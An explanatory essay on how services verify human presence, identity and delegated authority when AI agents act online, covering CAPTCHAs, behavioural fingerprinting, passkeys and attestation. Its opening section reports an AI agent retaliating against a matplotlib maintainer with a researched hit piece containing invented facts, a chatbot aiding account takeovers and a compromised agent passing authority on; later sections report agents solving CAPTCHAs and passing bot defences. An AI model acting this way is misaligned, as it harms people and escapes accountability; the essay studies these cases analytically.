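# Verifying human presence and delegated authority online, when the other party may be a person or an AI agent

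## What does a service need to know about who is on the other end?

Digital identity is the field that covers how a website, a bank or a public office establishes whom it is dealing with and what that party may do. The Georgetown researcher Renée DiResta writes in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that for thirty years people assumed most online exchanges had a human at the other end. AI agents weaken that assumption. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts online with little supervision, for example by browsing, booking or paying. The service that must decide whether to accept a payment, a vote or a piece of code is called the relying party. Depending on the case, it may need proof that a human is there, that a human approved what is about to happen, or that an agent has authority to act for somebody.

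In February 2026 the maintainers of matplotlib, an open-source chart-drawing library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month, had to deal with an AI agent and could not find out whose it was. The agent, using an account called MJ Rathbun, proposed a change meant to make the code faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the maintainers want a human behind every contribution who can show that they understand it. He had also set the task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal details and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented facts. Shambaugh described the incident in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and explained the beginner task in a second post under the same title.

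The maintainers knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent because the account identified itself as one. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could look up the owner or switch the agent off. Shambaugh, quoted by DiResta, wrote that "finding out whose computer it's running on is impossible". Larger organisations can be just as hard to trace. According to SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026), the AI company Hugging Face reported a break-in to law enforcement before it knew that the agent responsible was OpenAI's.

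Six days after the attack, the person running MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously. The fourth part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives that person's version. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and its owner switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The owner denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. Shambaugh could check these claims only against logs of the agent's public activity. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that its owner directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. In support of the last possibility, he cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a site for AI agents, though it is unclear how much of that was people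 prompting real agents. Shambaugh's odds are guesses, and he was the post's target, but no outsider has better evidence on whether a human approved it.

### Six separate questions

"Who is there?" turns out to be several questions, and a service may need the answer to only one or two of them.

- Is a human present? Human presence means that a living person is taking part in the interaction at that moment.
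- Is this a distinct human, or someone who has already voted, reviewed or signed up under another account?
- Which human is it? A passport or a government digital ID answers this one.
- Did a human approve this action? Human authorisation is a person's approval of one specific act, such as paying a stated sum to a stated payee.
- Who operates this agent? The operator is the company or person that runs it.
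- What may the agent do, and for whom? The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is its principal, and delegation is the principal's grant of limited authority to the agent.

In a briefing for public services and businesses (*Know Your Agent*, 2026), Tom Loosemore of the firm Public Digital also wants a service to know how to stop the agent, inspect what it did and put things right.

An employer can confirm in a job interview that a candidate is human and still be wrong about who the candidate is. DiResta reports that North Korean IT workers have used AI in interviews to win remote jobs at American companies. She also describes an employee of the engineering firm Arup who wired roughly $25.5 million to criminals after a video meeting with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. Even a real person may be acting for an AI agent. Agents have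 begun to hire people through a service called RentAHuman to do things in the physical world, and they could presumably hire someone to pass a human check too.

Counting people is harder than detecting one. If one person runs a thousand convincing agents, that person can pass a presence check for each of them, and a public consultation will record a thousand participants instead of one. The consultation needs to know that each participant is a different person, which it can establish without learning anyone's name. But the check is tied to an account, which someone else can later use. DiResta expects verified people to sell or rent their accounts, as already happens in banking. The record would then show one real, distinct person while someone else uses the account.

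A correct name also doesn't show that its owner approved anything. In a group chat that DiResta belongs to, a member had given an agent access to his WhatsApp account, and the agent answered a thread on his behalf. Everyone could see whose account it was, but the style was noticeably unlike his, and when someone asked, the agent acknowledged that it was a bot.

Knowing who operates an agent does not establish what the agent is authorised to do, either. Scammers asked Meta's support chatbot, which was clearly operated by Meta, to add new email addresses to other people's accounts. The chatbot did so, and the scammers then reset the passwords and took over the accounts. An agent can also pass its authority to another agent. According to an analysis quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), developers had authorised Cline, a coding assistant, to act for them, but when Cline was compromised in an attack,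 it passed that authority to a separate agent they had never approved.

The question "which agent is this?" can refer to several things. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the trained model, the agent as somebody has configured it (its instructions, persona and tools), and the particular process running on a particular machine, since thousands of processes can run the same configuration at once. They define delegated identity as a grant of authority that traces back to a principal with legal standing, and a model, a configured agent or a process can each carry one. They also warn that the same model can give different outputs on the same input, so even a sound credential for any of these doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave.

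### Ana's rail ticket

For example, Ana wants a return rail ticket within a given week and will pay at most €150. She asks an agent to buy it, and the agent finds one for €138.

The rail company can ignore several of the six questions. It needs to know whether Ana is a distinct human only if it is selling something like a promotional fare limited to one per customer, and it needs her name only if the ticket carries one. It does need to know that the payment will stand, and it can establish this in two ways. It can have Ana approve this purchase after seeing the train, the seller and the €138 price, which is human authorisation. Or it can use delegation, relying on what she told the agent beforehand to establish that she allowed the purchase, even though she never saw the €138 ticket.

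Delegating the purchase saves Ana a step but gives the company more to check. The price is under her limit, but the company must also check that the dates fall in the right week and that the ticket is a return. Ana did not say whether the €150 includes a booking fee, or whether she would accept a non-refundable ticket. Loosemore thinks the new problem is how to turn what a person told an agent into limits precise enough for another organisation to test and apply, without that organisation learning more about the person than it has to.

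### A person, a declared agent, or an agent in a person's session

If Ana buys the ticket herself, the company is dealing with a person. If she sends a declared agent, it identifies itself to the company as an agent and may also carry evidence of who runs it and what Ana permitted. The company can check that evidence and refuse the agent if the evidence is inadequate. MJ Rathbun was a declared agent but carried no evidence about its operator.

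An undeclared agent looks like an ordinary visitor, and the hardest kind to deal with works inside Ana's own browser after she has logged in. Perplexity's Comet browser has become the standard example because of a lawsuit by Amazon. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the shopper's own machine. When the shopper gives its built-in Assistant a task, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return. The browser itself requests every page from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so Amazon receives only traffic from a customer's computer.

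Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court threw it out on August 4, holding that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left that ruling in place in September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The judges were interpreting federal and Californian computer-crime statutes, and Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. The ruling doesn't help a shop tell whether the customer or the software made a particular click.

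Nobody has a good count of such visits. Loosemore reports that traffic to US shops from generative-AI services rose 4,700% in one year, but the traffic started from almost nothing, and most of it was people researching before they bought.

### Why a valid login no longer shows that a person is acting

A login involves both authentication and authorisation. According to the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, authentication means proving possession and control of an authenticator tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Authorisation is the decision to grant access, and it determines what the party may do once logged in.

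Suppose Ana signs in to the rail company's site with her password. So that she doesn't have to enter it again on every page, her browser stores a session secret, usually in a small file called a cookie, and sends it with each later request to show that the request belongs to the same login. If an agent then operates the browser, the browser sends the same secret with the agent's clicks. The company's check succeeds, as it should, because it tests only whether the software at the other end holds the secret. Human involvement is an assumption, which NIST's guidelines reflect by defining the "subject" of a digital identity as a natural person. IST's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, an account of an expert workshop, makes the same point about activity logs, which are also designed on the assumption that an identifiable human performs each action.

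A login has only ever proved control of an account. People have always shared passwords, and thieves have always stolen them, but these exceptions were mostly misuse, and a company could reasonably assume that every other login came from the customer. Now customers deliberately hand their sessions to software for ordinary reasons. Businesses do something similar with their own systems. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents an independent identity, while the rest run them on shared keys or on credentials inherited from people. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid session only as evidence of account control.

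An undeclared agent in Ana's session could buy a €180 ticket, and the rail company would see a logged-in customer paying with her saved card. The company would not know that the purchase exceeded her €150 limit, because she told only her agent about it.

### Credentials, signatures and tokens

Someone has to state that limit in a form the company can check. The general tool for this is a credential, a signed statement about someone or something. An issuer makes it, a holder keeps and presents it, and a relying party decides whether to believe it. If Ana's university issues her a student credential, she is the holder, and the rail company, as the relying party, gives her the student fare only if it trusts the university.

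The company can tell that the credential is genuine from its digital signature. The signer produces the signature with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can verify it with a mathematically linked public key. If someone alters the signed text, verification fails. A signature does not keep the text secret, and NIST points out that it does not protect against replay either, so a copied order for one €138 ticket would verify a second time unless it contained something like a one-time number. The signature also shows only that someone or something used the key, not that Ana meant to use it.

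Signatures usually work on a hash of the text. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and changing €138 to €139 gives a completely different value. Finding two texts with the same hash is impractical, so the hash can stand in for the whole order. Recovering the original from the hash is also impractical, unless the original is easy to guess.

An access token is a short-lived digital pass that lets software use an account or service. Its scope is the set of actions it permits. For example, Ana's agent might hold a token that lets it search for and book trains but not change her password. Many tokens work for anyone who has them, so a thief who copies one can use it until it expires or someone cancels it.

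A zero-knowledge proof addresses the opposite worry, that Ana will reveal too much. It lets her convince the company that a statement is true without showing the data behind it. For example, she can prove that she holds a valid student credential without revealing her name or university. The proof does not check whether the university was right to issue the credential, so it would still succeed if the university had enrolled someone who does not exist.

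These tools fit into two broad arrangements. In centralised identity, an identity provider runs the accounts and issues the tokens that other services rely on. Ana would sign in with that provider and agree to let her agent book trains, and the rail company would accept the agent's token because it trusts the provider. In decentralised identity, people and agents hold their own keys and credentials, and the services that rely on them choose which issuers to trust. Ana's phone might sign a permission for her agent, with the €150 limit written into it, and the company would check the signature against her public key. She might publish that key under a decentralised identifier (DID), which its owner controls through cryptographic keys without needing an account with any one provider. Her signature would show that the permission came from whoever controls the key, but the company would still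 depend on an issuer to have checked that the key holder is a real person, or that she is a student.

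## Can a website tell a person from an AI agent by testing or watching?

The rail company could try to find out for itself whether Ana or her agent is using its site. It could set a test that people pass and software fails, or record how the visitor types, scrolls and clicks. Neither method needs the visitor's cooperation, so in principle both also work on agents that don't identify themselves.

### CAPTCHAs

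The familiar test is the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes its rationale as economic. The task should be easy for a person but expensive for software, so that anyone registering accounts or copying pages at machine speed incurs the expense repeatedly. A CAPTCHA therefore assumes that people are better at the task than software. It also assumes that the visitor is the one who solves it, which is false when a bot's owner pays people to solve the puzzles.

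Luis von Ahn and colleagues described CAPTCHAs in 2003. Early tests used distorted letters, and when software could read those, designers turned to photographs, puzzles, audio clips and small games. In 2023 Searles and colleagues compared people's scores with the results of earlier published attacks. According to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), the bots were right 85% to 100% of the time and the people 50% to 85%. Many newer versions show a puzzle only if something looks suspicious. Google's reCAPTCHA, for example, checks cursor movements, cookies and browsing behaviour. Google also has a QR-code challenge that relies on the visitor's phone.

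*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current AI models do on puzzles of this kind. Its benchmark, Humanity's Last Line of Verification, has ten types of task, such as typing distorted text, clicking icons in a given order, dragging a slider into place and restoring a scrambled picture. Eight models clicked and dragged on the pages, looking at the screen again after each action. When only the final answer counted, average success ranged from 9.4% for Qwen-Max to 90.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Distorted text no longer stops the leading models, since four of the five scored 100% on it. Clicking icons in order was much harder, and even Opus 4.6 scored only 55.5%.

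For eight of the families, the benchmark can also check the solving process. The page records the clicks, drags and intermediate states, and it accepts a correct answer only if that record fits the way the puzzle is supposed to be solved. Success rates, in per cent, fell sharply:

| Model | Answer only, ten families | Answer only, eight families | Answer and process, same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
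| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The main results include no human scores, so they don't show how well CAPTCHAs can separate people from agents. Opus 4.6 lost nearly three-quarters of its successes when the benchmark also judged how it solved the puzzles, but rules that strict might reject many people too. The puzzles and rules are also specific to the benchmark, and Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce everything a commercial bot detector checks.

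Evidence on the stronger models released since then is thin. In September 2026 an OpenAI engineer reported that GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs (Lausson, 2026, *« I'm Not a Robot »*). According to 爱范儿, its levels include drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. In the same month Anthropic published a security report in which one of its models got stuck on a real CAPTCHA (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). According to an account quoted by Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the model, which is powerful enough that Anthropic restricts access to it, had to pick the shape that didn't match the others and went over the same images until the challenge expired. These reports don't establish a success rate for either model.

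*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on defences that websites actually use. The researchers built nine copies of a test site, each protected by a different defence or combination of defences, and sent six AI agents to fill in a form on each. OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, got through all nine. So did Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, when it ran on Sonnet 4.5. The most effective single defence was a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo, which three of the six agents never got past. All six agents ran on models older than GPT-6 Astra.

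hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, argues that they remain useful because they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down. That is plausible for someone opening ten thousand fake accounts. It doesn't help the rail company much with Ana, whose agent needs to solve one puzzle to buy one ticket.

### Looking at how a visitor solves a task

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a participant solves a task distinguishes humans from machines better than the score does. They call this a Process Turing Test. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company whose business is telling people from machines, so they have a stake in the answer.

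The researchers used 30 tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, each lasting less than a minute and at most ten rounds. In one, the player judges whether two rotated shapes are the same or mirror images. In another, the player draws cards from four decks with different risks. The researchers kept data from 97 people recruited online and collected 150 agent runs, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

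On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from the people's. For each task, the researchers trained one classifier to separate people from agents using only the result, such as accuracy or points won, and another using behaviour, such as whether a player stays with a deck after winning or which list items the player forgets. They report how well each classifier worked as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen agent run a more agent-like score than a randomly chosen human run. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a classifier that always ranked the pair correctly would get 1.

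On those 13 tasks, the mean AUC from results was 0.55, barely better than chance, as expected when people and agents have matching scores. The mean AUC from behaviour was 0.88, which is a clear signal, but the classifier still ranks about one in eight pairs of a person and an agent the wrong way round. That is a poor basis for refusing a customer after a single task, though combining several tasks would presumably work better. Two of the tasks were CAPTCHAs, on which people and agents scored about the same but clicked the tiles in different patterns.

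Some of this signal may come from the software around the model. The agents received a still screenshot at each step. A separate program turned their replies into clicks and keypresses, so a different program could leave different traces.

Training AI agents on human behaviour made them harder to tell from people. Rmus and colleagues tested this on three tasks that could be presented as text, using a new classifier to judge whether each run was human. It judged 20% or less of the off-the-shelf agents' runs to be human, compared with 44% for Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human choices. When Rmus and colleagues trained models to match the behaviour that the classifier measured, the average rose to 66%, and the largest model reached 90.5%. But the same kind of training gave only 20% when the model faced a different task from the one it had trained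 on.

A fixed test like this would therefore weaken once people knew what it measured. Rmus and colleagues suggest continually generating new tasks, which is reasonable given their results, but they didn't test whether this works against someone who keeps retraining an AI agent.

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at a university psychology department, offers some support for the idea that agents behave differently from people. Four models took each of ten online behavioural experiments ten times through an ordinary browser. Many sessions did not finish, and those that did reproduced some typical human patterns and missed others. The study did not test agent detection, so it does not show how reliably a website could use these differences.

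### Browser and behavioural fingerprinting

A website can also watch visitors without setting them a task. A browser fingerprint combines details a browser reveals about itself and its device, such as screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores. A behavioural fingerprint is the pattern of a visitor's typing, scrolling and pointer movements.

For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. They ran seven browsing agents on it, 1,000 times each, and had 56 undergraduates do the same tasks on their own computers. One of the agents was Comet, the browser in the Amazon case. Amazon saw only requests from a customer's computer, but a script on the page can also record typing and pointer movement. Comet pasted text into fields instead of typing it, and none of the seven agents moved the pointer continuously between clicks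 as people do.

The researchers scored their classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of sessions given a label that were labelled correctly) and recall (the share of sessions belonging under a label that were given it). An F1 of 1 means no mistakes. Classifiers using browser fingerprints alone scored only 0.82, partly because several agents ran in the same kind of browser on the same computers. Those using behaviour alone scored 0.999, and those using both made no mistakes on the test data.

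Wang and colleagues then switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. The tools from Cloudflare, which many websites use to filter traffic, fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the tools probably recognised it because it had identified itself. The comparison leaves out Cloudflare's paid products and favours FP-Agent, which had been trained on these seven agents on the same site.

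The near-perfect figures hold only for agents and tasks the classifier has already seen. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score from behaviour alone dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task they left out. With browser details added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. They did not test it on an unfamiliar agent. The combined classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and the classifier using behaviour alone needed about three. Most of the agents had typically finished by then.

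Fayolle and colleagues also covered a wider range of software in their study of the nine defences. They made 1,449 visits with 12 tools, including the six AI agents, and used information from the network connection and the browser, but not typing or pointer movements. Their classifier had to name the particular tool or recognise a human visit. It was right 59.6% of the time using internet addresses, 45.4% using the way the software set up an encrypted connection, 93.1% using browser details, and 99.3% using everything combined. Agents running in the cloud were easier to recognise than agents on a user's own machine, which share that machine's internet address and often its browser.

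The human data is the weak point, because all the visits came from the researchers themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux computers. This allows a fair comparison with agents on the same machines, but gives almost no indication of how often the method would mistake a member of the public for an agent.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, reached 100% accuracy with six agents, three traditional crawlers and human visitors, again on their own website. Three teams have therefore been able to tell the agents in their studies from the people. It is less clear how long such a classifier would keep working. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, studied the related problem of identifying which of 14 AI models an agent was using. They reached an F1 of up to 96% when the agent software stayed the same, but a classifier trained on one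 agent program did little better than chance on another. Training on both programs recovered much of the accuracy, so a website would have to keep collecting new examples as agents change.

### How many of the flagged visitors are people?

Even a good detector can flag many customers if agents are rare. Suppose the rail company has a million sessions, 2% of them by agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would flag 9,800 human sessions along with 19,000 agent sessions.

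| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| People | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

If the company blocks all 28,800 flagged sessions, it will turn away human customers in 9,800 of them, or 34%.

Let *p* be the share of sessions run by agents, *c* the share of agent sessions caught, and *f* the share of human sessions wrongly flagged. The share of flagged sessions that are human is then *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]. With the same detector, this share falls to 4% when agents run 20% of sessions and rises to 84% when they run 0.2%.

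The company would struggle to tell which of these cases it is in. Detection systems count traffic as automated only if it identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature (Fortune, 2026), so they count an undeclared agent they miss as a person.

The false-flag rate *f* matters just as much, and small studies can't measure it well. Wang and colleagues had a little over 500 human sessions and set aside a fifth of their data for testing. Even with no errors in roughly a hundred human sessions, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. That estimate also assumes the students resemble the company's customers. The study's precision figures don't apply to the company either, because more than nine in ten of the study's sessions came from agents.

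Commercial detectors see far more traffic and may do much better. AIMultiple, a site that compares business software, cites a false-positive rate below 0.01% that the vendor DataDome publishes for its own detector. If that means fewer than one person in 10,000 is flagged, the detector in the example would flag at most 98 people, about 0.5% of all flagged sessions. But AIMultiple explains the rate as "fewer than one human seeing a challenge per 10,000 served", which could also mean that fewer than one in 10,000 challenges goes to a person.

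### People who use assistive software

The error rate for a particular group can be much higher than the average. Someone who navigates by keyboard may never move a mouse. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence into a field at once, and a screen reader can take its user straight to a button. These actions can resemble the pasting and lack of pointer movement that distinguished agents in FP-Agent.

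Suppose 1% of the people in the example, or 9,800 people, use software of this kind, and the detector wrongly flags half of them and turns them away. Those 4,900 people account for half of all wrong flags. The detector wrongly flags only about 0.5% of everyone else, so its average rate of wrong flags is still 1%.

Nobody has shown that real detectors mistake people who use assistive software for AI agents, but the studies here can't rule it out. Wang and colleagues give no separate results for these users and acknowledge that undergraduates are a narrow sample. Visual puzzles also exclude blind visitors, who can't pick out the odd shape.

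A person may use an AI agent as assistive software. If Ana could not use the booking form and relied on an agent to fill it in, a detector could correctly flag her session as automated, but blocking it would still shut out a customer.

### Why detecting an agent does not show whether it has permission

Fayolle and colleagues note that some site owners may want to let agents in, for example to book a train ticket. Some tests even admit only agents. The rail company may welcome the sale, and is more likely to want to keep out a reseller buying up cheap seats or a thief using Ana's saved card.

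A fingerprint doesn't separate these cases. Ana's agent might run in the same browser and click the same way as the reseller's agent, and a classifier would then give both the same label. The thief might type Ana's stolen password by hand and pass every test for a human. The way Ana's own agent types and scrolls also wouldn't show whether it was keeping to her €150 limit.

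## Can a device confirm that a person is there?

The rail company can't see Ana, but her phone can register a touch, check a fingerprint or film her face. If the phone sends a signed statement of the result, the company can use that instead of guessing whether she is there from how she types and scrolls. It then has to trust whoever made the hardware and software that produced the statement.

### A passkey login, step by step

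A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current version of the web standard known as WebAuthn, sets out how browsers and websites use one. W3C calls the device or program that holds the private key an authenticator. When Ana registers, her phone creates a key pair for the rail company's web domain alone, keeps the private key and sends the company the public one. Each later login then goes like this:

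1. The company's server generates a random number, the challenge, and sends it to Ana's browser.
2. The browser records the challenge together with the address of the site that requested the login. It passes a hash of that record to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator prompts Ana for a gesture, such as a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
4. The authenticator adds data of its own, including a hash of the company's domain and some yes-or-no flags about step 3, and signs everything.
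5. The server verifies the signature with Ana's public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just issued, that the address is its own and that the flags meet its requirements.

The signature is Sign(*k*, *A* ‖ H(*C*)), where *k* is the private key, *A* is the authenticator's data, *C* is the browser's record, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Because *C* contains a fresh challenge, a thief can't reuse a copied response for another login. A fake rail site can't use it either, since the response would carry the fake site's address.

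Two of the flags concern the person. "User present" means that somebody made a gesture, typically a touch, but the authenticator didn't check who it was. "User verified" means that the authenticator checked a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint. The check happens on the authenticator's side, so the company receives the flag but not the fingerprint. If the "user verified" flag is set at several logins, it indicates the same user each time, although W3C warns that several people may know the PIN or have enrolled fingerprints on one device.

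A website that depends on verification has to require it. According to web.dev, Google's site for web developers, the default setting is "preferred", which allows a login to go ahead without verification and sets the flag to false. The rail company would need to choose "required".

### When the flags are weak evidence of a person

The signature shows that nobody changed the flags after the authenticator set them, but it doesn't show that they were true. W3C allows software-only authenticators and notes that data from one built into a browser may be no more trustworthy than the browser itself. Someone could give an agent a software authenticator that sets both flags without any gesture, and the signature would still verify.

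Some ordinary password managers set the "user verified" flag without verifying anyone. passkeys.dev's *Known Issues*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine versions of six products. Seven of the nine versions, including all five browser extensions, report a verified user without checking, even when the website requires verification. The list covers only providers with a known fault, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But the rail company can't tell from the flag alone whether Ana touched a fingerprint sensor or her password manager skipped the check.

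Synced passkeys add another difficulty. Ana may want her passkey on her laptop as well as her phone, so a password manager or cloud account copies it between them. Two more WebAuthn flags show whether the key may be backed up and whether it currently is. Once a key is synced, its safety also depends on the syncing account and on every device that can use the key. *Pass the Passkey*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on Google's synced passkeys in which malware on a compromised computer could log in with no user interaction, get around the verification requirement and extract all the synced private keys. An attacker has to get malware onto the computer first, but an AI agent with broad control of Ana's machine might already have some of the same access.

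NIST's identity guidelines accept synced keys at the middle of their three levels of login security. The highest level requires a private key that can't leave its device. The login provider Okta warns in *Configure the Passkeys (FIDO2 WebAuthn) access controls* that some authenticators may report that a key is tied to one device when it can be synced, so the backup flags are not a safe way to enforce this requirement.

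Attestation gives the company better evidence. At registration, the authenticator can sign the new public key with a separate attestation key, whose certificate identifies the authenticator's model. If the company knows that this model keeps its keys in a secure chip and always checks a fingerprint, it has good reason to trust the "user verified" flag.

### Google's QR-code challenge

The same idea can apply to a whole phone or computer. As the digital-rights group EFF explains, an isolated processor signs a description of the device's hardware and software, and the owner can't alter that description. A website can then block any device whose description it doesn't accept.

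Google uses phones this way in Cloud Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced the product on 22 April, with a QR-code challenge "to prove human presence" when a visit looks fraudulent. The challenge reached public preview on 24 July (Google, *Fraud Defense release notes*).

In the procedure described in Google's *Select challenge types*, Ana uses her phone to scan a QR code on her laptop. The phone runs the verification in its trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that ordinary apps can't reach. She then presses "Confirm verification" and "Done" on an Android phone, or just "Done" on an iPhone. The steps don't include a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, so they are evidence of an approved phone and a couple of simple actions, but not of who performed them.

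Google argues that sophisticated automation and click farms, where people solve puzzles for pay, can get past visual and audio challenges. Moving the check to a separate phone makes attacks harder to scale. But if Ana is already browsing on her phone, she taps a button instead of scanning a QR code, so the check doesn't involve a second device.

Zhen says the aim is to make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile. Whether it does depends on how many checks one phone can pass. Kushnir (2026), in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, puts the price of a suitable Android phone at about $30 and points out that a bot operator can point the phone's camera at a screen. If the phone passed 100 checks a day for a year, each check would cost less than a tenth of a cent. If Google allowed each phone only one check a day, opening ten thousand accounts in a day would take ten thousand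 phones, or $300,000. Google doesn't mention such a limit in its description of the challenge. Zhen reports an average 51% reduction in account takeovers for Fraud Defense as a whole, which doesn't show how well the QR code works.

The rail company receives a risk score and reason codes, according to InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA*. The score and codes can help the company decide whether to let the session continue, but they don't identify Ana.

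What Google learns is less clear. Google has to match the phone's response to the challenge on the rail company's page. Kushnir infers that Google can therefore record which device visited which site and when, even if the visitor uses private browsing. That seems technically plausible, but he doesn't show that Google keeps such a record. InfoQ reports that in 2026 Google made the websites that use reCAPTCHA legally responsible for deciding how their visitors' personal data is used. This may restrict what Google does with the data, but it still passes through Google.

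### The dispute over Web Environment Integrity

EFF considers the challenge as bad as Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 Google proposal for a visitor's device to attest to its browser, operating system and hardware. Google's proposed uses included detecting mass account creation and non-human advertising traffic, 9to5Google reported. Critics objected that websites could start to accept only approved software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) that this could have made it virtually impossible to build a new browser. The Chrome team dropped the proposal in November 2023, according to Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023).

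The QR code raises the same worry about phones. Android phones need Google Play Services to pass, so those running GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android that comes without it, fail by default, according to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026). But the new check is narrower in one respect than Web Environment Integrity, which would have examined the browser making the visit. Google describes a check on the phone. If Ana visits from a laptop, nothing in that description requires her to use an approved browser or turn off her ad blocker.

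Google calls mobile verification experimental and, for now, still offers visual and audio puzzles to anyone who can't complete it. This makes the exclusion of people without a suitable phone less serious, but an agent could presumably try the puzzles too. If Google removed the puzzles to keep agents out, it would also shut out people without a suitable phone.

Some of the critics have a commercial interest. Kushnir writes for Private Captcha, and Friendly Captcha published *Google Cloud Fraud Defense*. Both companies sell competing products. EFF makes much the same argument about control but doesn't sell a CAPTCHA. Kushnir prefers making each visitor's computer perform a calculation. This takes a lot of computing for someone running thousands of sessions but little for a single agent, and it doesn't test whether a person is there.

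### How Privacy Pass avoids tracking visitors

A website can use attestation without anyone compiling a list of the sites a device visits. Privacy Pass was developed in 2018 to spare users of the anonymity network Tor from repeated CAPTCHAs. The internet standards body IETF separates the attester, which checks something about the visitor or device, from the issuer, which produces a token. The visitor's browser then sends the token to the site.

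One way to make such tokens is a blind signature, which lets the issuer sign something without seeing it. In the RSA version, the issuer has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a private key *d*. Leaving out some formatting, it works as follows:

1. Ana's browser creates a random token, represented by the number *m*, and chooses another random number *r* to hide it.
2. The browser sends the issuer *b* = *m*·*r*^*e* mod *N*.
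3. The issuer signs this by computing *b*^*d* mod *N*, which equals *m*^*d*·*r* mod *N* because the keys are chosen so that raising *r* to the power *ed* gives back *r*.
4. The browser divides by *r*. It now has *m*^*d* mod *N*, a valid signature on *m*.

The site can verify the signature, but the issuer never saw *m* and can't match the token to the request it signed.

Apple has used Privacy Pass since 2022 for its Private Access Tokens, which come in limited batches and work once each. The design divides the information about a visit:

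| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Which device is asking, and whether it qualifies | Which site Ana is visiting |
| Issuer | Which site wants a token | Which device Ana is using |
| Site | That the visitor has a valid token | Which device obtained it, or what other sites it visited |

If Ana logs in, the rail company still knows whose account it is. The token only avoids adding another way to track her. Mozilla warns that the attester and issuer could track people if they pooled their information. It also objects that Apple's tokens give easier access only to people using hardware and software that Apple approves.

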